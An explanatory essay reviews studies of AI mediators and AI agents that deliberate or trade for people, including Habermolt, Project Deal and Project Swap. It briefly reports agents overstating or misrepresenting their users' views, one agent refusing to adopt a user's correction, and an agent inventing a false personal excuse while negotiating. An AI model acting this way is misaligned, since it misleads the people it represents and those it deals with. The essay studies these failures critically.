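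Tessler and colleagues (2026) claim that AI mediation could ease this trilemma, but not that they have solved it. On participation, they point out that a person couldn't combine a thousand opinions into one statement, while a language model can read them all at once. But the experiments involved groups of no more than five. A statement drawn from a thousand opinions is also hard to check, because at 65 words each, the opinions would run to 65,000 words and take more than four hours to read.

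They therefore suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would produce a statement for each table, then combine the statements of ten tables at a time until one remained. Anyone could inspect the intermediate statements. However, a concern shared by one resident in ten, spread evenly, would have only one supporter at each table. If every table's statement left it out, the later stages could not recover it.

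The simulated election gives each person's predicted ranking equal weight, but this isn't much use to someone whose ranking the model predicts badly. The researchers acknowledge that models may do worse for people who write in non-standard English or another language, and they propose letting participants see and correct the predictions. The machine also assumes that people state their opinions sincerely.

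The 2024 machine didn't check facts, so a group with ill-informed opinions could get an ill-informed statement. The researchers suggest adding an AI that uses a balanced set of sources to answer questions, but the 2024 experiments didn't test one.

Even if all of this worked, taking part would still take time. *Habermolt* points out that the machine speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read and write. At 15 minutes a question, the owner of flat 12 would spend 50 hours a year on the 200 decisions that might affect her.

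### People who never speak to one another

Participants in the experiments wrote to the machine and read what it wrote back. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sætra says it is a mistake to call this deliberation. In his view, people learn what others value partly through friction, such as arguments and emotional reactions, which the machine removes. He also notes that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another.

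Palomo Hernández adds in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that participants never have to defend a position to anyone who disagrees with it. They only write two short texts and evaluate two sets of statements. He argues that the machine treats their preferences as fixed inputs to satisfy, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to prefer. The experiments count somewhat against this criticism, since some participants changed their positions. A group statement can also contain reasons they hadn't considered, though they couldn't question the people who gave them.

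*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) takes a middle position, describing this as a very controlled form of deliberation in which people still collaborate indirectly by shaping a shared text. Tessler and colleagues reply that privacy also has advantages. People may be more honest when nobody can judge them, and in surveys participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. The researchers accept that a policy may be harder to carry out if the people who agreed on it don't trust one another, and that nobody yet knows how much this matters.

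The answer probably depends on what the group has to do afterwards. People who only need to agree on the wording of a letter may lose little by never meeting. But the owners of sixty flats will have to live with one another after choosing a repair, and a good argument in person might help them more than a well-drafted statement.

### Statements vague enough to win

The machine selects drafts that it predicts people will endorse, and a draft can win endorsement by being vague. All sixty owners could support "The building needs urgent repairs, and we should spend the fund where it does most good", but that statement wouldn't help the board choose between the roof and the lift.

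Tessler and colleagues concede that the machine might produce short, bland statements if it had to please a large group. They note that in groups of five, outside raters found its statements more informative than those of human mediators. But a statement that has to satisfy more people is likely to make fewer specific claims.

They also say that people can find common ground without agreeing on what to do. A statement might read, "We agree that we can afford only one repair, and we disagree about whether the lift or the pipes are more urgent." This would give the owners a clear question to vote on. The machine can write such statements, but it isn't specifically designed to favour them over a vague one that people would endorse more strongly.

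Some critics object to agreement as the goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a machine that generates consensus can produce. Palomo Hernández argues the designers misunderstood Habermas, who thought people need to be open to agreement to argue properly, not that a good argument has to end in it. He also says the machine can't let a discussion end with people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable. This seems too strong. The machine always produces a statement, but people can rate it badly, and after three sessions the assembly was no closer to agreement on Brexit.

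Pol.is, the tool behind the Seoul workshop's poll, avoids the problem by not writing a joint statement. The software groups participants who vote alike on one another's statements, and shows which statements divide the groups and which all of them support. Disagreement stays visible, and the words are the participants' own. But Pol.is makes little use of the reasons behind the votes, so it can't combine two half-acceptable proposals into a better one. The statements that every group supports may also be unrelated, in which case someone still has to turn them into a plan.

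### Who shapes the wording

Besides choosing the words that people vote on, a mediator or its owner can influence what the group discusses. In the experiments, the researchers used a DeepMind model to generate 10,000 questions from 175 examples they had written, then removed any they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that this left the political agenda to a company and its software. He accepts that participants could choose the questions themselves, so the problem is with how the researchers ran the experiments, not with the machine.

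Concerns about ownership are harder to address through design. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, complain that people enthusiastic about such tools do not examine who owns and profits from AI. Weinberg compares private control of deliberation software to privatising election infrastructure, and says public bodies often lack the staff to audit what they buy. Sætra worries that people will be less critical of a statement if they think a machine is neutral.

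Tessler and colleagues looked for political bias. In the virtual assembly, groups that saw more statements leaning towards "yes" weren't significantly more likely to move towards "yes". This is some evidence that the machine didn't push people towards its own view, but the test covered only nine questions and measured only whether a text leaned for or against a proposal. Two statements could get the same score even if one opened with the cost of a new lift and the other with the neighbour who can't climb the stairs. The researchers have published their questions and the human feedback they used for training, so outsiders can look for problems that the test missed.

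People can still vote a statement down, but so far they have only been able to choose among drafts from one company's model. The Schulze method works just as well on statements from other sources, so participants or a rival system could add drafts to the ballot. This would weaken the company's control over the wording without changing the rest of the procedure.

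## Habermolt: AI agents that deliberate in people's place

During a research fellowship, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public website that gives each user an AI representative. They wanted to spare people the reading and writing that the Habermas Machine requires. By late May 2026 the site had accumulated 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, according to *Habermolt*, the paper they wrote with three colleagues.

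### From an interview to a ranking

1. The user chats with her agent, which asks one short question at a time and saves what it learns about her values. This memory is a plain text document that the agent carries into every deliberation.
2. She sets a timer, which the builders call a heartbeat. Each time it goes off, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows her well enough. It doesn't ask her first. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews her on that topic.
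3. The agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences in her name. Its instructions tell it to open with a clear claim, avoid words such as "however", and admit it if her memory gives no clear position.
4. The agent reads everyone's opinions and, unlike the participants in the Habermas Machine, may propose a consensus statement itself if it thinks an important position is missing.
5. Each agent ranks every candidate statement, and the Schulze method picks a winner.
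6. The deliberation stays open. Whenever someone joins, adds a statement or edits an old contribution, the software recomputes the winner.

The Schulze method, as Habermolt uses it, needs a complete ranking from every agent, but a statement added late is missing from all the earlier rankings. The software inserts it into each of them at the median rank. Suppose five agents have ranked four statements, and four of the five put statement A first or second. When statement E arrives, the software places it third out of five in every ranking, so A beats E by 4 to 1, even if all five users would prefer E. The agents can move E up when their timers next go off, but it is unclear how often they do. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, and cite this as a sign that agents rarely revise their rankings.

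### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were. If agents fall back on the tendencies of the underlying model, their opinions should be more alike than their users' views are. Like the Habermas Machine's researchers, Low and colleagues represented each opinion as a list of numbers. They then scored each pair by cosine similarity, on which 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. They did not make the most direct check, which would be to compare an agent's opinion with one that its user wrote independently.

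| How the opinion came about | Number of opinions | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted alone, from memory | 766 | 0.745 |
| User ran the agent on outside software | 107 | 0.747 |
| Agent interviewed the user on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had what the researchers counted as a substantial memory of their user, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. The agents were also told to open with a clear claim, which may have made their first few words more alike than the rest.

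Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. If anything, opinions from longer memories were slightly more similar to their neighbours (the correlation between memory length and similarity was +0.15). Opinions from agents on outside software were just as similar, even though those agents presumably used a wider range of models, which suggests the problem isn't specific to one model.

If this happened in the block of sixty flats, forty agents with little information about their owners might all call for "a balanced maintenance plan". The ranking would then seem to show broad agreement among owners, even though much of that agreement came from the model. Correlated errors can similarly make a panel of models look more certain than it should.

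This evidence has two weaknesses. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users chose whether to be interviewed, so those who did may have cared more about the topic or held more unusual views. The researchers argue that the mix of users alone couldn't explain the gap, but that seems too strong without interviewing a random half of users and leaving the other half to their agents. Similarity is also an imperfect sign of misrepresentation, because users may really agree with one another, and an agent could write a distinctive opinion that its user rejects.

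An interview can distort the views it records. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys discuss a proposal to ban social media for people under 15. A parent will lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Some of the extra variety after interviews could therefore come from the questions.

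### Ten ways to write the group's statement

Letting the same agents write and vote on statements seems risky, because an agent may write to win the vote instead of to represent its user. To test this, Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's procedure with nine alternatives, using opinions from ten real deliberations. In some alternatives, a single model read all the opinions and wrote one statement. In others, a model wrote fifteen candidate statements and the agents only ranked them.

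Two AI judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results for representativeness and actionability. For representativeness, a judge read each agent's memory and opinion and assessed whether the statement fitted them better than a baseline statement written by a single model. For actionability, it rated the statement from 1 to 5. A bare principle, such as a call for ethical AI, scores 1. A score of 4 requires a named actor, a specific action and at least one binding detail, such as a deadline.

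| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT / Claude) | Actionability (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own procedure | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model, baseline | 50% / 50% by definition | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Habermolt's procedure produced the most representative statements, so the results didn't support the worry that agents would write to win. When the agents ranked fifteen model-written candidate statements, the winners did worse than the baseline. Combining the same rankings with a method other than Schulze made little difference.

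The researchers conclude that statements can be representative or actionable but not both, since a text that names an actor and a deadline will lose some supporters. This is plausible, but the size of the trade-off is very uncertain because there were only ten deliberations and the two judges' scores differed widely. Asking for specifics cut the preference rate from 62% to 26% in GPT's scores, but only from 93% to 87% in Claude's, which also showed actionability nearly doubling. The judges also compared statements with what the agents had written about their users, so a statement could score well by matching opinions that the users never held.

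Low and colleagues suggest having a model make the winning statement more specific. For the sixty owners, this might turn "We should repair the building responsibly" into "The board should sign a contract for new pipes by March". But the agents would have ranked only the first version, so they would need to vote again.

### Why corrections are rare and don't reach the past

Habermolt lets users change almost everything their agents do. Users can edit an agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them. Yet of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised an opinion.

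The other 83 may not have been satisfied. Low and Duys think people won't check their agents if the outcome of a deliberation won't affect them. If so, users might be more careful when their agents vote on a $49,000 repair charge. The low rate could also mean that most opinions were good enough. Nobody has asked a random sample of users to find out.

The few users who objected wrote 15 critiques, often complaining that their agents had overstated their views. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted the agent to acknowledge a second option alongside the one it had backed. These complaints may stem from the agents' instructions, which forbid them to hedge or present both sides. One user couldn't understand an opinion written in their name and asked for something simpler.

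The agents didn't always fix the problem. One user objected to a proposal for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

Correcting an agent usually changes only its later contributions. Suppose the agent for flat 12 has wrongly recorded that its user opposes all spending on lifts, and has posted that opinion in twenty discussions. She notices one of these posts and corrects it. The agent updates its memory and will represent her better next time, but the other nineteen posts remain unless she finds and edits each one, and a more active agent may leave her more to fix. Because the memory is a single block of text, the software has no record of which sentence shaped which contribution.

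The software also can't tell whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind. Low and colleagues propose asking her. Her answer would matter for the agent's old contributions, which were wrong from the start if she is correcting a mistake but accurate at the time if she has changed her mind.

### What counts as faithful representation

Similarity scores can indicate a problem, but they don't define what an agent should achieve. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent represents a person faithfully if replacing the person with the agent leads to an equivalent outcome. The agent doesn't have to use the person's words, so "The pipes can't wait" and "Please do the pipes first" are equally good if they have the same effect on the decision.

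An agent that exactly reproduced the person's behaviour would meet this standard, but so would many agents that didn't. Jarrett and colleagues measure the shortfall roughly like this:

gap = |expected payoff if she takes part − expected payoff if her agent does|

Suppose the owner of flat 12 values new pipes at 10, a roof at 6 and a lift at 0. If she attends, the block is equally likely to choose the pipes or the roof, so her expected payoff is 8. If her agent attends, the chances are 40% for the pipes, 40% for the roof and 20% for the lift, so her expected payoff is 6.4, a gap of 1.6. The full measure takes the largest gap across a range of decision procedures and ways of valuing the outcome.

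That range matters a lot. If 45 of the 60 owners vote for the roof, an agent that votes for the lift against its principal's wishes doesn't change the result, so its gap in that vote is zero. The mistake would show up only in closer votes or under different procedures.

Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea on data from the Habermas Machine, covering 1,662 group discussions and 2,290 people. They trained versions of Chinchilla to imitate people's critiques of a draft statement, and set aside the writing of 462 people for testing. One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model made much the same point, while the smaller one simply agreed with the draft.

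When trained models wrote one or all of a group's critiques, the estimated payoffs from the final statement fell little or not at all. Untrained models did significantly worse. These results are promising, but people still wrote their own opinions, which gave the agents fresh, relevant information that a Habermolt agent working from memory may lack. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual critiques, so when only one critique in a group came from a model, an AI judge found little difference between good and bad agents.

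People never judged the final statements either. Another model estimated how strongly each participant would agree with them. Jarrett and colleagues accept that only human endorsement can establish that an agent is faithful. They intended the agents for simulations that help designers improve a procedure before using it, and say they aren't advocating the agents as substitutes for human accountability.

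### What 746 people thought of their agents

In a larger experiment, reported in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) did ask people about the agents that had spoken for them. They recruited 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities on each of several AI policy topics. On the economy, for example, the priorities were growth, laws protecting human jobs, higher taxes on AI companies and a universal basic income. Each person went through three processes in random order, with a different topic each time.

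- In Direct Discussion, the person debated with four AI agents playing members of the public, companies and governments.
- In Pluralistic Agents, an agent interviewed the person with an opening question and two follow-ups, then argued for her in a discussion with four other agents.
- In Single AI, one model interviewed the person, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget by itself.

In the first two processes, a separate model drafted a budget after each of three rounds. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for Direct Discussion, 6.9 for Pluralistic Agents and 6.1 for Single AI. They rated the first two as about equally fair.

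The paper's headline figure is that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between Single AI and Direct Discussion, which matches the result of one questionnaire. On the ratings out of 10, agents closed 0.8 of 1.5 points, or just over half the gap, and on ratings given during the discussions they closed about 40%. People clearly preferred having an agent to leaving everything to a single model, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure.

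Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said themselves. The agents' instructions, which prohibited inventing views or accepting a proposal on the person's behalf, probably helped. Some participants were still unhappy. One felt "no agency in the discussion", and another thought the agent had been "steamrolled".

How accurate people thought their agents were explained almost none of their preference for speaking for themselves, so predicting people's views better may do little to make them happier about being represented. Speaking for themselves also meant debating AI agents, which some participants found hard to keep up with. When asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, participants split about evenly, but none had tried a human discussion in the study.

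People's approval is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because they gave it soon after a short interview, about a hypothetical budget, and may not have noticed subtle omissions. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* also raises the concern that people who help build their own agents may trust them too much. That 2026 work included a plan to compare each agent's survey answers with the person's own, which is a harder test than asking people whether they like their agents.

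### Agents that talk more and concede less

Even accurate agents can give some people more influence than others. Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing made-up people had to write rules for groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed, and 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some kind of action. The researchers then switched to budgets to force the agents to disagree.

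They then ran 5,947 budget discussions with different instructions for the agents. They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one the represented person wanted, on a scale where 100 means identical. If someone wants a 40/30/20/10 split and the group chooses 25 for everything, the four differences add up to 40, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a score of 80. People gained influence if they told their agents to write more, cooperate less or state exact percentages. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later in a round, or if they were built on Claude Opus 5 rather than on four other companies' models.

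In a follow-up using only Gemini models, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes if her agent had taken part than if it hadn't. Telling the agent to state her percentages brought it another 2.5 points closer, and each ten extra words per message brought it 0.36 points closer. If that rate holds at any length, an agent that writes 100 words per message instead of 5 would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from having an agent take part at all.

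Owners who knew this could tell their agents to be long-winded and stubborn, and quieter owners would lose out. Habermolt limits opinions to a few sentences, which removes the advantage of being long-winded. But Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could send in several agents or tell one to exaggerate.

### If the absent person never changes her mind

Suppose the agent for flat 12 initially favours the pipes, then reads that the lift has just failed its inspection. If it keeps arguing for the pipes, it is passing on an opinion that a questionnaire could have collected. If it switches to the lift, it commits its principal on record to a repair for reasons she has never heard.

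The agents in Anthis and colleagues' study could adapt the position they argued for, but they had to present the new position as one the person might come to hold, without claiming that she had changed her mind. This is honest, but it doesn't establish whether she would have been persuaded.

People represented by agents can change their minds if they follow the discussion. In the same study, participants' own budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points when agents spoke for them and 15.4 when they spoke themselves, a small but statistically significant difference. These participants were present and answering questions while their agents talked, whereas a Habermolt user may not know a discussion is happening. No comparison group answered the budget question twice with nothing in between, so some of the movement may just be inconsistency in people's answers.

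Low and colleagues don't know whether Habermolt changes its users' views. Someone who reads a winning statement might be persuaded by it, but they couldn't distinguish this from the effect of something she read elsewhere. In their article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Low and Duys accept that much of deliberation's value lies in the process, and that people who always send an agent may lose the habit of arguing things through. They also accept that predicting what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for her. They respond that agents should speak where people would otherwise go unheard because bringing them together costs too much.

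That defence works best when the group mainly needs information. A board that wants to know which repair absent owners prefer is better off with slightly outdated opinions than with none, provided the opinions are really the owners' own. The defence works less well when owners need to understand why they lost a vote and accept the bill, because an agent can report their objections but can't be persuaded for them.

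A better design might have the agent bring its principal the strongest argument against her position and ask whether it changes her mind. If one in twenty of her 200 yearly decisions raised such an argument, and each took five minutes to consider, she would spend 50 minutes a year on them. Habermolt's weekly email is similar, but it highlights what she might want to correct rather than arguments that might persuade her. About half of the recorded critiques followed a one-off email asking users to review risky actions, so reminders seem to bring some people back.

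## Project Deal and Project Swap: Claude agents that traded for employees

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. This was slightly riskier than using Habermolt, where a user doesn't lose money or property if her agent misstates her opinion. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the week-long market, during which the company secretly varied the quality of people's agents. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a follow-up in which agents exchanged books and the researchers checked how well each agent modeled its principal's tastes.

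### One set of belongings, four markets

All the volunteers in Project Deal worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

1. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what she wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how her agent should behave. One man asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.
2. The answers went into written instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. Anthropic later paid each person $100 as a gift card, plus what her agent had earned and minus what it had spent.
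3. The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software called on them in random order, and an agent could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language, with no set format for offers.
4. Nobody could intervene. The agents didn't consult their principals during a negotiation or ask them to approve a deal.
5. People met and handed over the goods.

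These agents were representatives with full authority to close a deal, so the interview was an employee's last chance to influence the outcome. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people, belongings and interviews. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People could watch one market of each kind on Slack, but learned which one counted only after completing a survey. The market that counted used only Opus, so nobody lost real money by having the weaker model.

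This design makes it possible to compare the same person's results with different models. If someone sold less with Haiku than with Opus, the reason can't be that she had less appealing things to sell. The difference could still be luck, since a market run twice under identical conditions won't produce identical deals.

In the market whose agreements were honored, agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. These were worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. One seller's agent asked around $75 for an old folding bicycle. The cowboy agent pointed out that it needed repairs and offered $55, and they settled on $65.

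This is good evidence that agents can find trading partners and agree on prices without help. It is weaker evidence for the claim by Shahidi and colleagues that agents will make deals people would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic didn't run a market in which employees traded for themselves, so nobody knows how many of the 186 deals employees would have made through an ordinary noticeboard. Giving everyone $100 also encouraged people to buy. Still, 46% of those asked said they would pay for a service like this.

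### What the stronger model was worth

In the table below, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item, sold by each model in different markets | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
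| Price when selling, adjusted for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying, adjusted for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.63 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.217 points higher | 0.378 |

The differences in the number of deals and in prices were statistically significant. The difference in the chance of a sale was close to significant, and the difference in satisfaction was not significant.

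The $3.64 figure comes from 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent. The two adjusted figures use all 782 deals in the four markets. These sums are small, but so were the prices. Half of all items sold for $12 or less, and the mean price was $20.05. At the mean price, a buyer with Haiku paid roughly 12% extra.

The price gap was sometimes larger for individual items. The folding bicycle fetched $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer. An Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same stone and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Both agents worked from the same interview, so the gap seems to come from how they bargained, including their opening prices, and from which buyers happened to turn up.

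Anthropic warns that its adjusted price figures might overstate the Opus agents' advantage. The company assigned models at random, but not trading partners, so Opus agents may have found keener buyers without being any better at haggling. The seller earns the same amount either way, but the difference matters to anyone trying to build a better agent.

Much of the price advantage also comes at the other party's expense. An Opus seller gets $2.68 more and an Opus buyer pays $2.45 less, so if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, prices would rise by only about 23 cents. Lower transaction costs, by contrast, can leave both sides better off.

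The extra deals could have benefited everyone, since people normally trade because both sides gain. People averaged between five and six deals per market, counting both purchases and sales, so two more is a large increase. But Opus agents may simply have reached buyers before Haiku agents did. The market that counted, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. One of those three was also all Opus, and the totals vary by chance, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that giving everyone better agents would have produced many more deals.

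Making more deals isn't always good for the principal either. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### Did people notice that they had the weaker agent?

Anthropic asked people to rate how fair each deal was, from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so a fair deal would score 4. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. The company concludes that people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, got worse deals and didn't seem to notice.

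The fairness ratings alone are not very strong evidence for this, because opposite complaints can average out to a score near the middle. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, for example, the ratings of overcharged buyers and underpaid sellers who had both used Haiku would cancel out. Satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, and they didn't differ significantly either. But the satisfaction estimate is too imprecise to rule out a true advantage for Opus of about half a point on the seven-point scale.

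People also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made for them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. If people were equally likely to prefer either result, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time (p = 0.345). With so few people, the split would need to be at least 20 to 8 to be statistically significant. People may have been indifferent, or about 60% may prefer the stronger agent's results and the experiment was too small to show it.

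People in Project Deal showed no clear preference, even though they saw the results from all four markets before they answered the survey. They did not see which model had produced which result. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) attributes the lack of preference to people seeing the deals they got but not the ones they might have got. That would be true in an ordinary market, but people in Project Deal had far more information than a normal customer.

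One plausible reason is that the objects mattered more to them than the prices. Someone who pays $14 for a book she has wanted for years is probably happier than someone who gets a dull one for $11.50. If so, a person can lose money because her agent is weaker and still be almost as satisfied, at least when the sums are this small. She might care more if she added up the losses, which at about $2.50 a deal would come to around $14 over five or six deals.

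A principal who wanted to check her agent could ask what similar items had sold for, or have a second model negotiate the same sale in a simulation. Neither would be worth the trouble for a $12 item. But if the 12% overpayment held for larger deals, a weak agent would add about $27,000 to a board's $220,000 roofing contract, which would easily justify getting a second quote. Project Deal can't show whether the percentage would hold, since its agents mostly traded household items between colleagues.

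Stronger agents may go mainly to people who can pay for them. The French technology site Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its personal agents, called dots, for subscribers to two paid ChatGPT plans, and that Meta charges people who exceed the free allowance for its Muse model. According to Clubic, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School told the Financial Times that agents could help people who never had the time or money to hire a negotiator, but could widen inequalities if the wealthy get the best ones first.

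People who negotiate for themselves may also face a disadvantage. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between comparable products or academic papers. The models favoured descriptions written by other language models more than human evaluators did. If this carries over to markets, an owner who writes her own listing could lose out to one whose agent writes it, even before anyone discusses price.

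### Telling an agent to drive a hard bargain

Some volunteers tried to gain an advantage through their instructions. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Claude read the interviews and sorted people by whether they had asked their agents to bargain aggressively.

Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold. Aggressive sellers' items sold for roughly $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjustment for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, but this difference was not significant either.

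This is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, because people chose their own instructions, and those who asked for aggressive agents may have differed from the rest in other ways. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that the way people prompt their agents does affect how well the agents perform.

The result also applies more to instructions about manner than to instructions about content. An asking price is an instruction about content, and people who named higher ones got more money, although they may have owned more valuable things. Exact figures also helped agents in the budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues. The owner of flat 12 should therefore probably spend her ten minutes telling the agent which repairs she would accept and how much she could pay, rather than how tough to sound.

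The agents did follow instructions about style. The cowboy agent described itself sighing, tipping its hat and gazing into the sunset as it negotiated. Some agents also made things up. One agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The outing went ahead and the invention did no harm, but a false claim about a bicycle's condition could leave the principal with an angry buyer.

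### Exchanging books without money

Money makes it hard to tell whether an agent has served the person it represents well, because the agent can get a good price on something that person doesn't want. Project Swap mostly avoided this problem by having agents trade books. Anthropic employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to one another and negotiated swaps, with the aim of getting everyone a book they would enjoy. Clubic reports that 201 people took part.

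Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared that ranking with the one from the participant's agent. On average, the two rankings agreed on which book to place higher in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27 pairs. Random guessing would agree on about half.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is clearly better than guessing, but an agent choosing between two books for its principal would still pick the wrong one about four times in ten. Some of these mistakes wouldn't matter, because people often have no strong preference between their sixth and seventh choices. People might also rank the books differently if they repeated the exercise a week later, so an agent probably couldn't realistically score 100%.

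The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This addresses a weakness of Project Deal, which had only two mixed markets. In a single run, an agent might get a popular novel just because it happened to speak first. If agents on the same model do better across dozens of runs, luck is a much less likely explanation.

According to Clubic, half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also try to see that everyone left with a book. The instructions did change behaviour, as the cooperative agents were twice as likely to accept a book that ranked lower on their list. But on a score of how good a book each agent obtained, the ruthless agents were only 0.02 points ahead of the cooperative ones. The difference between models was six times as large, with agents running on Opus 0.12 points ahead of those running on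 Haiku.

Cooperative agents may have lost so little, despite accepting worse books twice as often as ruthless ones, because such trades were rare. If, for example, ruthless agents accepted a lower-ranked book in 3% of trades and cooperative ones in 6%, their average results would barely differ. Accepting a worse book might also have put an agent in a better position for its next swap.

Instructions had a small effect in both experiments. Project Swap's evidence is more convincing because the researchers set the instructions themselves, but they compared only two attitudes to bargaining. Instructions can also describe a principal's preferences, such as "no crime novels, and I've read everything by Le Guin", and neither experiment tested how much more detail of this kind would help.

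### Bad bargaining or bad information

An agent can bring back a disappointing book because it failed to get the one its user wanted or because it misjudged what she wanted. Suppose a woman would most like a history of Venice. Her agent may know this but fail to get the book because it made a clumsy offer or someone else moved faster. Or it may think she prefers thrillers and negotiate skillfully for one. A stronger negotiator would help in the first case, but in the second it would only be more likely to get her the wrong book.

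Project Deal had examples of both problems. The agent that sold a ruby for $35 had as much information about its principal as the one that got $65, so its problem was mostly bargaining. The agent that bought its principal a second snowboard judged his taste well but evidently lacked the information that he already owned one.

In Project Swap, Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their principals. The 61% match makes this plausible, since negotiating skill can't correct a mistaken ranking.

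It also changes what the stronger model's advantage means. The score on which Opus led by 0.12 points used the ranking Claude had drawn up, not the person's own, so it measures how well an agent got what Claude had inferred the person wanted. If agents make 100 swaps that each look like an improvement, and their judgement is right 61% of the time, 61 people end up with a book they like more and 39 with one they like less. Better bargaining would produce more of these swaps without improving the ratio.

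The two experiments' results are reasonably consistent with each other. A stronger model gets a better result when agents know the goal, such as selling a bicycle for as much as possible. If an agent instead has to find something a person will enjoy, missing information seems to be the larger problem, and this is also the weak point of the argument from limited attention.

A longer interview might help. The results of *Should I State or Should I Show?* on learning from past choices suggest that access to records of what someone has bought or read might help too. An agent could also ask the user before it commits. The man with two snowboards could have answered "I can get you a snowboard for $75, do you want it?" in a few seconds. Anthropic is preparing negotiating norms for its agents and is reportedly considering, among other questions, when they should go back to the user mid-negotiation.

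### Colleagues, cheap goods and one company's models

The participants in both experiments were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents. They probably knew more about prompting than most people and may have been more forgiving of Claude's mistakes, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of how the public would feel. Only 52 of the 69 people in Project Deal finished the survey, and if the other 17 were less happy, the published ratings are too high. The price comparisons are less affected because they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

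Anthropic sells the stronger model, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that stronger models get better deals. It did publish its statistical methods and the results that weren't statistically significant. But a replication by researchers who don't sell models would be stronger evidence than another experiment by Anthropic.

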